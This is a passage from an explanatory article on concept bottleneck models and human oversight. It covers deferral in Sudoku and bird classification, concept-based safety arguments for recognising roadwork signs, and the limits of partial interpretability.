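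One of their examples shows how deferring should work. For a photograph of a sparrow, the system deferred to the simulated person on only five of the 112 concepts, and it needed those answers to identify the species correctly. But a real person might have had to guess, because those concepts were hard to make out in the picture. Grass covered part of the bird's underparts, for instance, and its back was barely visible.

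Deferring has a built-in weakness as a form of oversight, because the program selects what the person sees. If the encoder is confidently wrong, which can easily happen when the images change, the person never receives a question. Deferring works better for sharing routine work, and a second task in *Measuring What Matters* measures how much work it can save.

In this task, a model checks pictures of completed Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model may pass a board to a person, but it must be right on 99% of the boards it decides itself. An ordinary network could decide only 2.6% of the boards at this standard, while the bottleneck model decided about 80%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each of the remaining boards, the bottleneck model's share rose to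 84%. Checking all 27 raised it to 88.5%, but the extra labour outweighed the gain. The differences between amounts of checking could be due to chance, but the large gap between the two kinds of model could not.

The task also shows how small concept errors add up. If each concept is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 27 is wrong is

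$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^{27}$$

With an error rate of 1%, 24% of boards would have at least one wrong concept, and with a rate of 3%, 56% would. When the researchers made the digits harder to read, the share of boards with a wrong concept grew by a similar amount, and the model decided only 59% of the boards without help.

### A safety argument for traffic signs

Engineers and auditors also oversee models, both before anyone uses them and after something has gone wrong. In the car industry, safety standards require a manufacturer to present a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) examine how concepts could strengthen such an argument. Their example is an assistant for motorway construction zones that hands control back to the driver when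 it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is to miss the sign.

A manufacturer's claim that an ordinary network recognises a high enough share of roadwork signs doesn't show whether the network looks at the right features. Costa de Araujo and colleagues therefore describe the 43 kinds of sign in a German dataset using 43 concepts for colour, border, shape, numbers and symbols. This lets them add requirements for how reliably the model detects the white background, red border, triangle and construction symbol on a roadwork sign. They also propose rules that a program can check while the car is driving, such as that every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape.

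On 12,630 test images, the bottleneck model named an average of 97.3% of the signs correctly over 50 training runs, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. The best bottleneck model missed only one roadwork sign. To check whether its labels depended on its concepts, the researchers compared the two for every image. The label and all the concepts were right for 12,288 images, and both were wrong for 285. For the other 57, the label was right although at least one concept was wrong. The label was never wrong when all the concepts were right.

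Costa de Araujo and colleagues call this internal coherence and treat it as support for the safety argument. The coherence supports the claim that the label follows from the concept values, because the label predictor receives only yes-or-no values. But each kind of sign has its own combination of concepts, so naming the sign from the right combination is little more than looking it up in a table. The result doesn't show that the "triangle" value comes from detecting a triangle. The researchers assigned concepts to each kind of sign rather than to each photograph, so the encoder could meet the requirements about triangles and borders by recognising the whole sign, much as the bird encoders seem to recognise the species. They acknowledge the related problem that strongly correlated concepts make it hard to tell whether the model has learned each one.

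The runtime rules also have a gap. The paper illustrates four errors, and applying its rules to them gives the following results.

| True sign | Model's answer | Wrong concept values | Do the rules flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | No |
| Ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | No |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | No |
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | Yes |

The rules catch only the case in which the model found no colour or shape. When the model missed the roadwork sign, it detected everything except the construction symbol. The remaining features, a white triangle with a red border, make a valid yield sign. Rules about plausible combinations cannot catch an error that turns one real sign into another, which is the most important kind of error here.

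The researchers also propose measuring a failure's severity by counting wrong concept values. The missed roadwork sign has only one wrong value, so it would rank among the mildest possible errors, although it is the one that could leave a driver unprepared. Counting wrong values is useful for finding badly degraded images, but a measure of danger would have to account for what the car does next.

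Concepts still made the failure easier to diagnose. An engineer can see that the model recognized the sign's shape but missed its symbol, and can look for training images with small or dirty symbols. With an ordinary network, she would know only that it had confused two signs. Costa de Araujo and colleagues admit that traffic signs are an easy case, because people designed them from a few clear features. Listing the features that make up a pedestrian would be much harder.

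### Causes of failure that are not on the list

The traffic-sign requirements cover only properties that someone thought to name. If a model fails because of a sticker on the sign or low sun behind it, no concept value represents the cause. An engineer may see the effect in another value, such as the triangle concept being marked absent, or may see nothing unusual.

The robots in *Measuring What Matters* show how this can happen even when annotators are careful. Pointy feet make a robot more likely to be a Glorp, but only six of the ten foot shapes appear in the training images. Annotators of these images might list the six shapes as separate concepts and never name the property they have in common. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes, so the correct label for all six foot concepts is "absent" for those robots.

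With every listed concept at its true value, the model was right about 77% of the unfamiliar robots and 92% of the others. When the list contained "pointy feet" instead, the figures were 91% and 93%. A person reviewing the first list would find no wrong value to correct, even for the unfamiliar robots the model got wrong.

The researchers tested three designs that let information beyond the listed concepts reach the label, but even after perfect corrections none outperformed the ordinary network. The concept embedding model contained information about the feet, but that information was hard to use. A probe trained on the unfamiliar feet could read their shape almost perfectly, but a probe trained only on the familiar shapes often misread it. An overseer who looked only at the concept values would not see this information.

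An attacker who can alter a model's inputs or training data may also be able to manipulate its concept values, so normal-looking values don't prove that the model is working properly.

### What partial visibility is worth

Defenders of concept models can still argue that seeing part of a model's reasoning is better than seeing none. An ordinary network also fails for unnamed reasons, and it gives the user no intermediate values to check. On the robots with the incomplete list, one perfect correction raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 77.6% to 83.5%, and correcting everything raised it to 85.7%. The list lacked an important property, but people who knew the listed ones could still repair many errors. In the email study, participants also caught more of the model's mistakes when they could see its concepts.

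This is a good argument for showing concepts to people who will use them, but it doesn't settle whether to replace an ordinary network. In the robot task, the ordinary network was right 88% of the time without help, more often than the bottleneck with the incomplete list, even with perfect corrections. Seeing part of how a model works can also falsely reassure people. On the sparrows that the model misclassified, participants who saw its concepts did no better than those who saw only its label.

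Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to judge objectively, and when users are willing to engage with them. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a third of users may ignore the chance to edit concepts. Partial corrections can also do harm, which is another reason to guide users towards particular concepts instead of leaving them to choose.

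The person also needs the authority to reject the final label when every listed concept looks right. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Pugnana and colleagues, much of the gain came from letting people answer the final question themselves. A hospital could prepare by testing its radiologists on cases where every concept value is correct but the grade is wrong, and counting how many of those grades they reject.
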